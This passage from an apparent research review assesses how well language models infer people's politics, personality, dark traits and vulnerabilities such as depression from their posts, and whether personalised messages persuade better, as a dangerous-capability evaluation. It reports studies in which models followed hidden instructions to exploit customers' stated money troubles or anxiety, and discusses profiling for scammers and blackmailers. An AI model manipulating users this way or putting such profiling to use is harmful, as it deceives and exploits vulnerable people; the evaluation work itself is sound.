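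Many of the "general" texts came from forums closely related to politics. GPT-4o had sorted the forums by their descriptions, and it put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/FOXNEWS under news, r/climateskeptics under science and r/AskLibertarians under philosophy. The stricter test's score of 0.722 is therefore a better estimate than 0.799 of what GPT-4o could infer from the writing of someone who avoids politics. Even 0.722 may be too high, because the classifier that removed the political text was unreliable on Reddit.

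### The people missing from the test

The study by Lee and colleagues included only Republicans and Democrats, in equal numbers. Real populations also contain moderates, supporters of small parties and people who never vote. Suppose a model classifies 80 per cent of partisans correctly, but 40 per cent of the population support neither party. If the model must assign everyone to a party, only 48 per cent of its answers will be right. A model that could answer "neither" might do better, but the prompt didn't allow this, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o would use that answer correctly.

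The partisans were also unusually committed. The Reddit users had joined a party's forum and won approval there, and the Debate.org users argued with strangers for fun. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) had already shown how much this matters with older software. They applied the same methods to politicians, to people who named their party in their profiles, and to ordinary users who only sometimes mentioned politics. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for the politicians but barely 65 per cent for the ordinary users. Even these ordinary users were more political than most, since human readers following the study's strict rules could label only 262 accounts from a pool of 10,000.

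Those labels were still guesses. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead paid 3,938 Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They collected a second group in the usual way, by finding accounts that followed four politicians from one side and none from the other. For each pair of opposing groups, they trained a program on the users' political vocabulary and measured how often it correctly identified the conservative out of two people.

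| Groups compared | Chance of telling which person is conservative |
|---|---|
| Followers of conservative and liberal politicians | 97% |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 79% |
| Conservative and liberal | 68% |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 59% |

The method was the same in every row, so the fall from 97 to 59 per cent comes from the choice of people. When the program had to place everyone on the full seven-point scale, its best accuracy was 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

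A language model should do better than these programs, but it faces the same difficulty with moderates, who write less about politics. Political terms made up nearly 3 per cent of the words written by the politicians' followers and less than half a per cent of those written by moderates. Pagan and colleagues ran the closest test of a recent model on surveyed people. The results for ideology were weak, but the test used only single tweets.

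Some researchers now rely on models rather than people for the labels. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), a study of search systems, labels the author of a Reddit post as liberal, centrist or conservative if GPT-5.4-mini and the small open model Qwen3.5-4B agree on the label. Such labels may be good enough for comparing search systems, but not for measuring profiling, since the two models may agree because they share stereotypes.

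The Debate.org results may also partly reflect memorisation, because members' arguments and stated parties had been online for years before GPT-4o came out. The Reddit comments, from around September 2024, are mostly too recent to have been memorised.

The results may not carry over to other countries either. Lee and colleagues used only English text and American parties, and the other political tests described here were American too. In Britain, someone who leans left could support Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens or, in Scotland, the Scottish National Party, so knowing their leaning doesn't identify their party. Owning a pickup or going to church may also be a poor clue to someone's party outside the United States. People whose government punishes its critics are likely to be more careful about what they post than Americans on Reddit are, so a test on Americans could overstate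 how useful a model would be to that government.

### From party to particular opinions

Knowing a person's party isn't enough to know what they think about abortion or a new tax. Suppose a model identifies the party correctly 80 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of each party's supporters take the party's side on some issue, with the parties on opposite sides. A guess based on the inferred party is right if the model has the right party and the person agrees with it, or if the model has the wrong party and the person disagrees with their own. That comes to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. It would be lower on issues that divide the parties less sharply. A model can do better only by finding evidence of the person's view on the issue itself.

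*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa et al., 2025) tested nine small open-weight models on data from Debate.org. The models predicted whether a user would agree with a statement, given the user's earlier positions, demographic details, or both. The demographic details included political and religious ideology where users had stated them, so the models were often given information that a profiler would have to infer. Even with both kinds of information, their average macro-F1 was only 0.578, compared with 0.505 with no information about the user. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 0.635.

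The average covers questions as different as whether God exists and how valuable bishops are in chess. Religious beliefs were the easiest to predict. For politics, information about who someone was improved predictions, and replacing it with their earlier positions did no better. For sports and entertainment, the earlier positions were more useful. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of the time, and larger ones would probably have done better.

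Newer and larger models still struggle with a harder version of the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, collected 2,499 cases in which a Hacker News user joined a discussion. The models saw the user's comments and positions in up to eight earlier discussions and had to predict which of about six positions the user would take in the new one. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 27.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, did about as well as the two Geminis. Some of the discussions were not political, and GPT-5.5 had defined the positions and labelled the comments, so some of the errors may be in the answer key.

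Asking the same model several times didn't help. Four attempts by Gemini 3.7 Flash usually produced the same answer, and in about two-thirds of cases none was right. Repeated guesses from the same text are even less independent than guesses from different posts by one person. When the model was made to suggest more varied answers, the right one was among them 73 per cent of the time, but the model picked it in only about a third of those cases.

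Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the person's own history mattered. They built a system on Qwen3-8B in which one part assessed what the person's past comments implied about the new question. When they gave that part someone else's comments instead, accuracy fell from 28.0 to 25.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rest of the system still had the right person's history, so this doesn't show that the history was useless. But a model can get some answers right by predicting what people in a discussion usually say, and a test that doesn't swap the histories would count those answers as profiling.

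## How well do models infer personality?

People can judge how extraverted they are only by comparing themselves with others, whereas they know directly which party they voted for. Psychologists make that comparison with questionnaires, in which people typically rate statements about themselves from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* describes a version of the Big Five Inventory with 44 statements, eight to ten for each trait. The shortest version, the BFI-10, has two per trait. For conscientiousness, they are "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". Agreeing that you are lazy should lower your score, so researchers subtract that answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 for thoroughness and 2 for laziness scores 4 on both and averages 4, which may be high or low depending on what other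 people score.

Most researchers ask the model for a number on the scale the volunteers used. A few use other scales, such as Piastra and Catellani, who asked for a score between −0.5 and +0.5, and Di Cursi and colleagues, who asked for a 1 or 0. Researchers usually give the model no examples of people with known scores, which is called zero-shot prompting. The model therefore can't learn how the people in a study tend to answer, and its 4 for conscientiousness may not mean what a volunteer's 4 means. This doesn't affect a correlation, which depends on how people compare with one another, but it matters to an employer who rejects everyone below 3.

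### GPT-4 on Facebook updates

The best-known early test is in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023). The researchers took 1,000 adults from the full myPersonality data who had answered all 100 questions of a Big Five test and posted at least 200 status updates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each person's latest 200 updates, about 3,400 words, in batches of 20. The researchers averaged the ten batches' scores and ran everything three times.

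| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.26 |

GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.31 with the questionnaire, which would let it rank two people correctly on a trait about 60 per cent of the time. The word-counting program that Park and colleagues trained on more than 66,000 users of the same app had reached 0.38. GPT-4 came fairly close without any training for the task, but its ability to understand sentences didn't make it more accurate than a program that only counted words.

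Splitting the updates into batches may have lowered the model's accuracy. A model that sees 20 updates at a time can't connect someone's joke about being lazy in March with the marathon they finished by October. Most of the correlations were close to their maximum well before the two-hundredth update. This shows that averaging more batches is of little use, but more text might still help a model that reads it all together. Current models could read all 200 updates at once, but Peters and Matz didn't test that.

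The researchers checked whether the models treated men and women alike. By questionnaire, the women in the sample were more agreeable and more neurotic than the men. Both models rated the women higher on every trait except neuroticism, where their ratings didn't differ significantly by sex. They therefore missed the largest gap in the questionnaire scores and added three that the questionnaires didn't show. Their scores were also less accurate for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Yet the models ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women, and adjusting for sex barely changed the correlations between their scores and the questionnaire scores. This means the correlations didn't come just from stereotypes about the sexes.

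The evidence on age is thinner. Peters and Matz report better accuracy for younger people, but only from GPT-3.5. Its errors for older users were larger on openness and conscientiousness but smaller on agreeableness. GPT-4 showed no such differences. The average age was 24, so many of the "older" users were still in their twenties.

### Later tests on posts

Results from 2025 were no better. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, the best correlations Piastra and Catellani obtained from GPT-4o, on essays and tweets, were between 0.25 and 0.29. Asking the model how confident it was made its trait scores slightly worse.

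Di Cursi and colleagues' own test included 14,221 Reddit posts by 1,608 people who had personality scores, and language models failed to beat the best older systems. The researchers conclude that such models are not yet suitable for the task. That is fair for the way they used the models, but an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should read the result with care. Half of the Reddit posts were 25 words or shorter, and the models judged each one separately. The simpler of the two prompts also told the models, "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person," which is the opposite of what a profiler wants. GPT-4 often refused or evaded the question, so its poor results partly reflect a tendency to avoid answering rather than a lack of ability.

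All these tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or small open models. They can't show what a leading model of 2026 would infer from a whole account.

### What went wrong with interviews

The interview study by Zhu and colleagues used newer models and got weaker results. It drew on interviews with 555 American adults, conducted for several studies of how people cope with stressful jobs, illness and other upheavals. The interviewers asked about recent emotional and social experiences, and the participants filled in the BFI-10 in the same session. Of the 555, 518 had usable scores and transcripts, which averaged about 3,000 words. The first version of the study tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a DeepSeek model of the same size. The published version, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), added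 GPT-5 Mini.

The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. In the first version, no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. When the models predicted answers to single statements, the people they predicted would agree with "is outgoing, sociable" were slightly less likely than others to do so. Zhu and colleagues also sorted everyone into low, medium and high groups. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), never exceeded 0.11.

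The BFI-10 is a crude measure of personality, but that can't fully explain the low correlations. Even if its two questions per trait had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for the noise would raise a correlation of 0.25 to only 0.35, and one of 0.15 to 0.21.

The models rated people too highly, especially on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Out of 518 people, they placed nearly 300 more in the high group than the questionnaires did. Di Cursi and colleagues describe the same bias in the Czech experiment with short letters, where GPT-4 often answered "high" and rarely "low". But when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people from their Facebook writing, they underrated agreeableness and conscientiousness and overrated neuroticism. This is probably because people are polite and put together when a researcher interviews them, and grumble on Facebook. If so, evaluators would have to work out a separate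 correction for each kind of text.

The models' scores agreed with one another much more than with the participants' own scores. When GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama and DeepSeek scored traits without reasoning step by step, their agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. They were evidently responding to something in the transcripts, which Zhu and colleagues suggest was often a passing state rather than a trait. For example, one participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and friends. The model gave an extraversion score of 4.5, but the participant's own score was 2.0.

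Public posts are less prone to this problem because 200 updates may cover a year of good and bad weeks, on subjects the writer chose, whereas an interviewer picks the subject and sees the person on only one day. But people write posts for an audience and leave out what doesn't suit it. Someone may tell an interviewer about a quarrel they would never mention online. A model's poor score on interviews is therefore weak evidence of how well or badly it would do on posts.

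A simpler possible explanation for some of the failure is the way the researchers prepared the transcripts for the models. They removed the punctuation and filtered out common words with a standard software library, whose usual English list includes "I", "am" and "not". If they used that list unchanged, "I am not lazy" reached the models as "lazy". This filtering made sense for programs that counted topic words, but a language model needs the common words to follow who did what.

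### When people write or talk for the test

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) came to a much more favourable conclusion in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial models score people from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks, including ratings by people who knew the person and scores from purpose-built machine learning models. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* turned this into a claim that AI can predict personality "as or even more accurately than those closest to you". As with the earlier claim about Facebook Likes and spouses, "accurately" means in agreement with self-reports.

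Daily diaries avoid much of the trouble with interviews, because one unusually sociable week matters less when there are other days to set against it. Wright and colleagues also got their best results by averaging the seven models. The gain from averaging depends on how much the models agree with one another. If each of k models has a correlation of r with the questionnaire, and any two models have a correlation of c with each other, the average of their scores has a correlation of

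r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

If r is 0.3 and c is 0.7, averaging seven models gives 0.35. Adding more such models could not raise this above 0.36, because averaging can't remove the mistakes they share.

However, the result doesn't carry over directly to public writing, because people rarely post a stream of consciousness for strangers to read. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates passive assessment, in which a model reads what someone has already written, from active assessment, in which it questions them. A 2024 experiment, summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, shows that this difference matters. Heinrich Peters and colleagues had 600 Americans complete a 60-question personality test and chat with GPT-4. When the chatbot's job was to assess their personality, its scores correlated with the test at about 0.44 on average.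 It did worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant. A scammer who is already exchanging messages with a victim can ask questions too, so a test on public posts alone will underestimate what that scammer could learn.

### The Dark Triad from 266 people

The Big Five leave out some traits a misuser might want to know about. Psychologists use the name Dark Triad for narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). Leberecht, Nedderhoff and two colleagues tried to predict all three from Facebook posts. StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) summarises their study, which appeared in the *Journal of Research in Personality*.

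The researchers reused data on 266 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks. Each person had supplied their 15 most recent updates and answered a questionnaire for each of three traits. The researchers turned each person's updates, age and sex into 144 numbers, such as how often the person swore, and gave these to seven conventional machine learning programs rather than a chatbot. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, came closest to the true scores for all three traits. It did clearly better than the other programs in 15 of 18 comparisons.

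The StudyFinds headline goes far beyond what this design could establish. The researchers measured the typical size of each program's errors, and they say the figures are meaningful only relative to one another. The figures show which program was most accurate, but not whether it predicted personality well. An obvious check is to compare its errors with those from guessing the sample average for everyone. A random forest tends to predict close to that average when the clues are weak, so it could have the smallest errors even if it had learned very little.

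Linear regression, the simplest program, performed badly, and StudyFinds takes this as a sign that flexible methods suit the task better. But the small sample may be enough to explain the result. If the researchers trained the programs on four-fifths of the people, the regression had to estimate 144 weights from 213 people. Under textbook assumptions, its typical error on new people would then be more than 75% larger than with the correct weights, even if the relationship between words and traits were linear.

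Small samples make every other figure less precise too. An observed correlation of 0.25 among 266 people could reflect a true correlation anywhere from 0.13 to 0.36. Among the 4,824 people whom Park and colleagues used for testing, the range would be 0.22 to 0.28. Findings about individual clues are even less certain, because if none of 144 clues had any real connection with a trait, about seven would still pass the usual test of significance by chance. Only five of the 266 people are in the top 2 per cent for psychopathy, too few to show whether a program would find such people in a crowd. A sample of 266 can give a rough answer to whether posts contain any signal at all, and some guesses about words for a larger study to check.

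One of those guesses is that swearing goes with psychopathy. Another study of dark traits, *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), casts doubt on it. Hedrih (2026) reports in *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced* that people who scored high on dark traits said they got into more uncivil exchanges online. But the researchers found no connection between the traits and the toxicity of these people's actual Reddit comments, or any other language feature they measured.

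### Is the text the limit, or the questionnaire?

The Reddit result may mean that people with dark traits write much like everyone else, so their comments don't reveal those traits. Or it may be that the questionnaire measures how people like to describe themselves, in which case someone who enjoys seeming ruthless would claim both the traits and the fights. Researchers disagree in the same way about why the correlations for personality in general are low.

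If ordinary writing holds only weak traces of personality, better models won't help much. The strongest evidence that the traces are weak is that GPT-4 did no better than a program that counted words. The chat experiment also supports this, since GPT-4 did better when it could draw out more revealing text.

But the models tested so far may not use all the evidence in the text. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring a large set of written answers. Agreement with self-report rose as the models became more sophisticated and the researchers adapted them more closely to the task, and zero-shot prompting did worst. Because every method scored the same text, the text can't have been the only limit on agreement. Nearly all the chatbot results on public posts come from zero-shot prompting.

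People are not perfect judges of themselves, which is the basic argument against the questionnaire. 360info makes this point about the GPT-4o study and suggests using trained human judges as well. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) cites Connelly and Ones, who found that other people's ratings often predict someone's grades and job performance better than the person's own ratings do, and that several raters predict better than one.

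A model's scores can also contain useful information that the questionnaire misses. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* tested a chatbot that interviews people about their past behaviour, and found some evidence that adding zero-shot scores of the answers to self-reported personality improved predictions of work outcomes. Wright and colleagues likewise found that their models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health. Neither result proves that the models judged people's personalities more accurately than the people themselves did. An articulate interview answer may predict success at work because it shows verbal ability, and a diary that mentions sleepless nights may predict poor mental health even if the model hasn't measured neuroticism. This distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether models can infer personality, but hardly matters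 to someone who wants to misuse the scores.

Comparing models' inferences with other people's ratings instead of self-reports may not make the models look much better. *Beyond Self-Reports* cites a comparison in which people's ratings of themselves differed little, on average, from the ratings others gave them, so self-flattery can't be the whole problem. Other people's ratings also have faults. They are especially needed for dark traits, because skilled manipulators can't be relied on to describe themselves honestly. But *Self- and informant-based comparison of Dark Triad scales in German adults* (2026) reports that researchers who want outside ratings of these traits usually just reword the self-report questions, with little evidence that the result is valid.

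Peters and Matz have the most direct evidence on this question for public posts. For 68 of their users, a Facebook friend had also filled in a ten-question test about them. On average, the friends' ratings correlated at 0.30 with the users' self-reports. GPT-4's scores correlated no better with the friends' ratings (0.28) than with the self-reports (0.31). On conscientiousness, however, the model and the friends agreed with each other more than either agreed with the user.

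A sharper question is whether the model and the friends still agree once self-reports are taken into account. Suppose a volunteer calls herself very agreeable, while her friends and the model both put her in the middle. The usual scoring counts that as an error by the model. If such cases are common, the model has noticed something that she hasn't, or won't admit. The partial correlation measures this. It estimates how closely the model and the friends would agree among people who had all described themselves in the same way:

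(r_mf − r_ms × r_fs) / √((1 − r_ms²) × (1 − r_fs²))

Here m stands for the model, f for the friends and s for the self-report. With the averages from Peters and Matz, the partial correlation is about 0.20. That would be interesting if it were real, but with 68 people it could easily be chance. A test would need about 200 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of that size. The friends should also be people who know the volunteer offline and don't follow the account. Facebook friends have probably read the same updates as the model, and may also have mistaken jokes about being lazy for sincere statements.

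## How well do models find vulnerabilities, and does that help exploit them?

For the purpose of testing a model, a vulnerability is a state or trait that makes a person easier to deceive, coerce or harm. The writer of the invented hospital post is vulnerable because she has lost money, hopes to get it back and hasn't told her husband. Knowing this would help a fraudster much more than knowing her score on agreeableness.

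Some vulnerabilities are lasting traits, such as trusting strangers too readily or acting on impulse. Traits change slowly, so evaluators can compare a volunteer's posts from last year with a questionnaire the volunteer fills in today. Grief, debt and loneliness usually pass, so the posts and the answers should come from the same few weeks. Otherwise, a model that correctly infers grief from posts in March may be marked wrong if the volunteer answers the questions in October. A scammer needs recent information too, since someone who was desperate for money two years ago may be comfortable now.

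Other facts are useful as leverage, such as an affair or an illness that someone hasn't mentioned at work. They give a blackmailer power only if the victim wants to keep them from somebody, so evaluators have to ask volunteers who already knows the fact as well as whether it is true. Many people won't write the answer on a form. Agents that search the web can find affairs and hidden relatives, but inferring a secret from a person's own posts is a different ability. The woman's loss is both a passing state and leverage. Even if she got the money back, a blackmailer could still threaten to tell her husband.

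### Detecting depression

Depression is the best-measured vulnerability. Psychologists have well-tested questionnaires for it, and researchers have tried for more than a decade to detect it from social media posts, mostly so that someone can offer help early. Depression can leave people isolated and less able to resist pressure, though it doesn't make them gullible.

A yearly competition called eRisk has tested software for detecting depression on Reddit users since 2017. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 909 users, 102 of whom the organisers had labelled as depressed. The software received each user's discussions one at a time, including other people's comments, and could raise an irreversible alert after each one. The best run found 94 per cent of the depressed users with a precision of 77 per cent, or about 96 correct alerts and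 29 false ones. Half of the correct alerts came within the first eight discussions.

The 2026 test had 523 users. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) lists precision and F1 for the teams that completed it, from which recall can be calculated.

| Run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 in 2025 | 77% | 94% |
| Best F1 in 2026 | 80% | about 86% |
| Highest precision in 2026 | 95% | about 57% |
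| Flagging everyone (2025 sample) | 11% | 100% |

The run with 95 per cent precision would be the most useful to a blackmailer. At the other extreme, eight of the 50 runs in 2025 flagged almost everyone.

These samples contain a higher proportion of people with depression than most populations do. *WPG-MoE* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 332 million people with depression worldwide, or about 4 per cent of the population. If the best 2025 run made errors at the same rates in a population with that rate of depression, its precision would fall from 77 to about 52 per cent.

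Chiu's account of the false alarms is more informative than the scores. During development, every version of the software gave the same nine users from the comparison group a depression probability above 97 per cent. These users wrote sympathetically about depression, drawing on other people's experiences or their own past episodes. Every version also missed the same three depressed users, never giving them a probability above 30 per cent even after hundreds of discussions.

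Some of the classifier's success may have come from differences in how much people wrote. At every stage, the depressed users in Chiu's training data had written about 2.6 times as much as the comparison users, and word count was one of the classifier's inputs. It could therefore have learned partly to identify people who write a lot. If depressed people elsewhere don't write more than others, relying on word count would cause errors.

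Most misusers would not train a classifier, so a test of chatbots is more relevant. In *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models read people's posts and fill in a 21-question depression questionnaire as those people would have. They then checked whether each model's total fell in the same band as the user's own, using four bands from minimal to severe. With their method, GPT-5.2 matched the band for 40 per cent of users in one dataset and 48 per cent in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it for 36 and 52 per cent.

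With an earlier method, Gemini had scored only 23 and 19 per cent, slightly worse than picking one of the four bands at random. With the new method, a small open model with 14 billion parameters scored 34 and 44 per cent, nearly as well as the two leading models. So how testers use a model can matter more than which model they choose. But a 2023 system that relied on extra manual annotations had already reached 50 and 51 per cent.

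The two datasets cover only 70 and 80 people, so each percentage could easily be off by ten points. The results from the second also seem to leave some people out, because Gemini's 52.11 per cent matches 37 out of 71 but no whole number of people out of 80. If the other nine counted as failures, its score would be 46 per cent. Most of the models chose low scores too often, so they would probably miss many of the most severely depressed people.

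Models are even weaker when they haven't been adapted to the task. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* tested how well software sorts individual posts by mental health condition. An unadapted language model classified 58.7 per cent of posts correctly and missed a third of those about suicidal thoughts. Further training on labelled examples raised its accuracy to 88.6 per cent, and a smaller specialised model reached 91.9 per cent. Because the study tested individual posts, these figures don't show how well any of the three models would judge a whole account.

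CLPsych, a workshop series that also runs competitions, comes closest to testing whether models can detect temporary states of mind. Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*, asked teams to follow a person's posts over time and find the moments when their mood switched abruptly or got steadily worse. This information could show a scammer when to approach someone. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, came first in a related task, identifying the dominant state of mind in each post, by taking a majority vote among three open-weight language models. They trained separate classifiers to find the moments of change and came fourth. Such tasks measure agreement with people who read the posts, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the writers' own reports of how they felt at the time.

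### The trouble with "I was diagnosed"

Many depression datasets begin with a search for sentences such as "I was diagnosed with depression". *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) describes how researchers built the dataset for CLPsych's 2015 competition. They searched Twitter for such statements, had a team check that the matches looked authentic, and paired the writers with other users of similar apparent age and sex. The version that study used had 475 people in each group. The eRisk collection follows the format of an earlier one by Losada and Crestani, who also looked for stated diagnoses.

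A post that states a diagnosis may be a joke or a song lyric, or the diagnosis may be ten years old. *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text* (2022) checked the users in one such dataset and judged only about 20 per cent to be genuine cases of current depression. Li and colleagues also found labelling errors in a large Chinese dataset and corrected them by hand before using it. Someone who recovered years ago may still write differently from other people, so a model can score well on these labels without being able to tell who is depressed now.

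People who announce a diagnosis are easier to detect. Li and colleagues had annotators sort 360 depressed users by the kind of evidence in their posts. Six existing detectors did well on users who openly disclosed their depression or described symptoms over a long period, but worse on those with only a few telling posts. People who hide their depression are likely to resemble the users the detectors missed. Many of them can enter a dataset built from disclosures only by accident, as part of the comparison group, where the test counts a model's correct guess as a false alarm.

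Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested how much such labels distort results, using schizophrenia instead of depression. They trained one classifier on 861 followers of a support organisation's Twitter account and another on 412 people who had stated a diagnosis. For a third, two clinicians read posts by 635 people who had stated a diagnosis, and the researchers used the 153 whose statements seemed genuine. All three did well on new people labelled the same way but poorly on 88 patients whom doctors had diagnosed. A classifier trained on patients' data did much better on those patients.

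The classifier trained on the support organisation's followers did worst, probably because relatives, charities and doctors follow such accounts too. Checking the statements helped, since the classifier trained on the 153 did best of the three. Some of the drop may have come from the change of platform rather than the labels. The three training sets came from Twitter, while the study also used Facebook data, and classifiers often lose accuracy on a different platform. Even so, an evaluator can't assume a high score on self-declared cases will carry over to patients.

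Questionnaires and clinical interviews give better labels, but researchers have often used them with text other than public posts. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a review of the field, lists studies of clinical interviews, text messages and written answers about pregnancy, and several of these studies had fewer than 250 people. The severity test by Xu and colleagues is unusual in combining public posts with the writers' own questionnaire answers.

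### Money, loneliness and scams

Financial distress, loneliness and susceptibility to scams matter more to a fraudster than depression does, but none of them has an established test like eRisk. The closest test for financial distress is a task on pathological gambling that eRisk ran from 2021 to 2023. Software can also predict income from Facebook to some extent, but income is a poor guide to distress because a high earner with large debts may be closer to ruin than a careful pensioner. A sound test would ask volunteers about missed bills and debts in the same month as their posts and perhaps, with their consent, check the answers against a credit report.

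Loneliness would be easier to test, because psychologists have good questionnaires for it and people can answer them truthfully without risking much. In the Facebook study *Head versus heart*, people's posts added very little to what their age and gender already revealed about loneliness. But the study used old software, so its result is a poor guide to what a current chatbot could infer from a year of someone's posts.

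No sound test shows whether a chatbot can identify, from public posts, the people who would fall for a scam. The main obstacle is knowing who these people really are. Some victims are too ashamed to report what happened, others don't yet know they were scammed, and many people who have never lost money to a scam have never encountered a convincing one. Whether someone has lost money therefore depends on luck as well as susceptibility. Sending volunteers a realistic fake scam would give better answers, but evaluators would be deceiving people they had chosen because they might be easy to deceive.

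More is known about what models do when a person states a vulnerability outright. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants. In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a 150-dollar voucher or a 420-dollar refund. Without other instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

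Jiang and colleagues repeated this with 540 scenarios, comparing each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was no issue. Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or lack of money to push the hidden goal. The nine open models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to do this when the customer said money was tight, and 6.7 points more likely when the customer said they were anxious. Saying they had nobody to talk to made no difference. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pushed the goal.

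No real customers took part, so the results show how readily the models try to exploit people, not how well they succeed. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o advised real people while pursuing a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful.

### Does a personal message persuade better?

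A better profile is more dangerous if it makes a message more effective. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that experiments on personalised persuasion have had conflicting results on whether it does.

In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals tailored to people's personalities, politics or moral values. Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, these messages were more influential than messages not tailored to the reader. The researchers measured influence mainly by people's own ratings of the messages, and someone can rate an advertisement as persuasive without buying anything.

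Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, found no such advantage. They gave GPT-4 the demographic and political details of 8,587 people and had it write messages about political issues. The tailored messages shifted opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.226). Based on these figures, tailoring is unlikely to have helped by more than about one point.

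*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 was given the opponent's age, sex, education, politics and similar details. With these details, it had 81.2 per cent higher odds than a human debater of increasing the opponent's agreement, with a wide uncertainty range of 26 to 161 per cent. An increase of 81.2 per cent would turn an even contest into one that GPT-4 won 64 per cent of the time.

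That figure compares GPT-4, given personal details, with human debaters. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, which suggests that the details alone made the difference. But GPT-4 without the details was already about as persuasive as the human debaters. Measuring the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them, and 900 people are too few to do that precisely.

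*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by less than one percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade increased it by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent.

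These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues' two experiments compared tailored messages with strong general ones from the same model, which left little room for improvement. Salvi and colleagues compared a model with people. The type of personal information also differed. A message about a phone can appeal to an extravert's love of parties, but knowing someone's age and political party may not suggest a better argument about immigration. In a conversation, the model can also learn what matters to someone from their replies, so a profile written in advance adds less.

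Studies also measured different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found seven suitable studies, which between them measured attitudes, intentions, compliance, support for policies and how effective people thought the messages were. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charity appeals in which changing a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations. Results based on ratings may therefore overstate how much tailoring changes what people do.

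These results are not very reassuring about vulnerabilities, because the profiles in the political experiments contained facts like age and party, not a recent bereavement or a hidden debt. A blackmailer with a real secret doesn't need to be persuasive. The experiments also assigned people to messages at random, so they couldn't measure the benefit of choosing whom to approach. In the earlier gambling example, choosing targets from a model's list multiplied the number of victims by seven, and a message that worked 20 per cent better would add far fewer.

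### Personalised phishing

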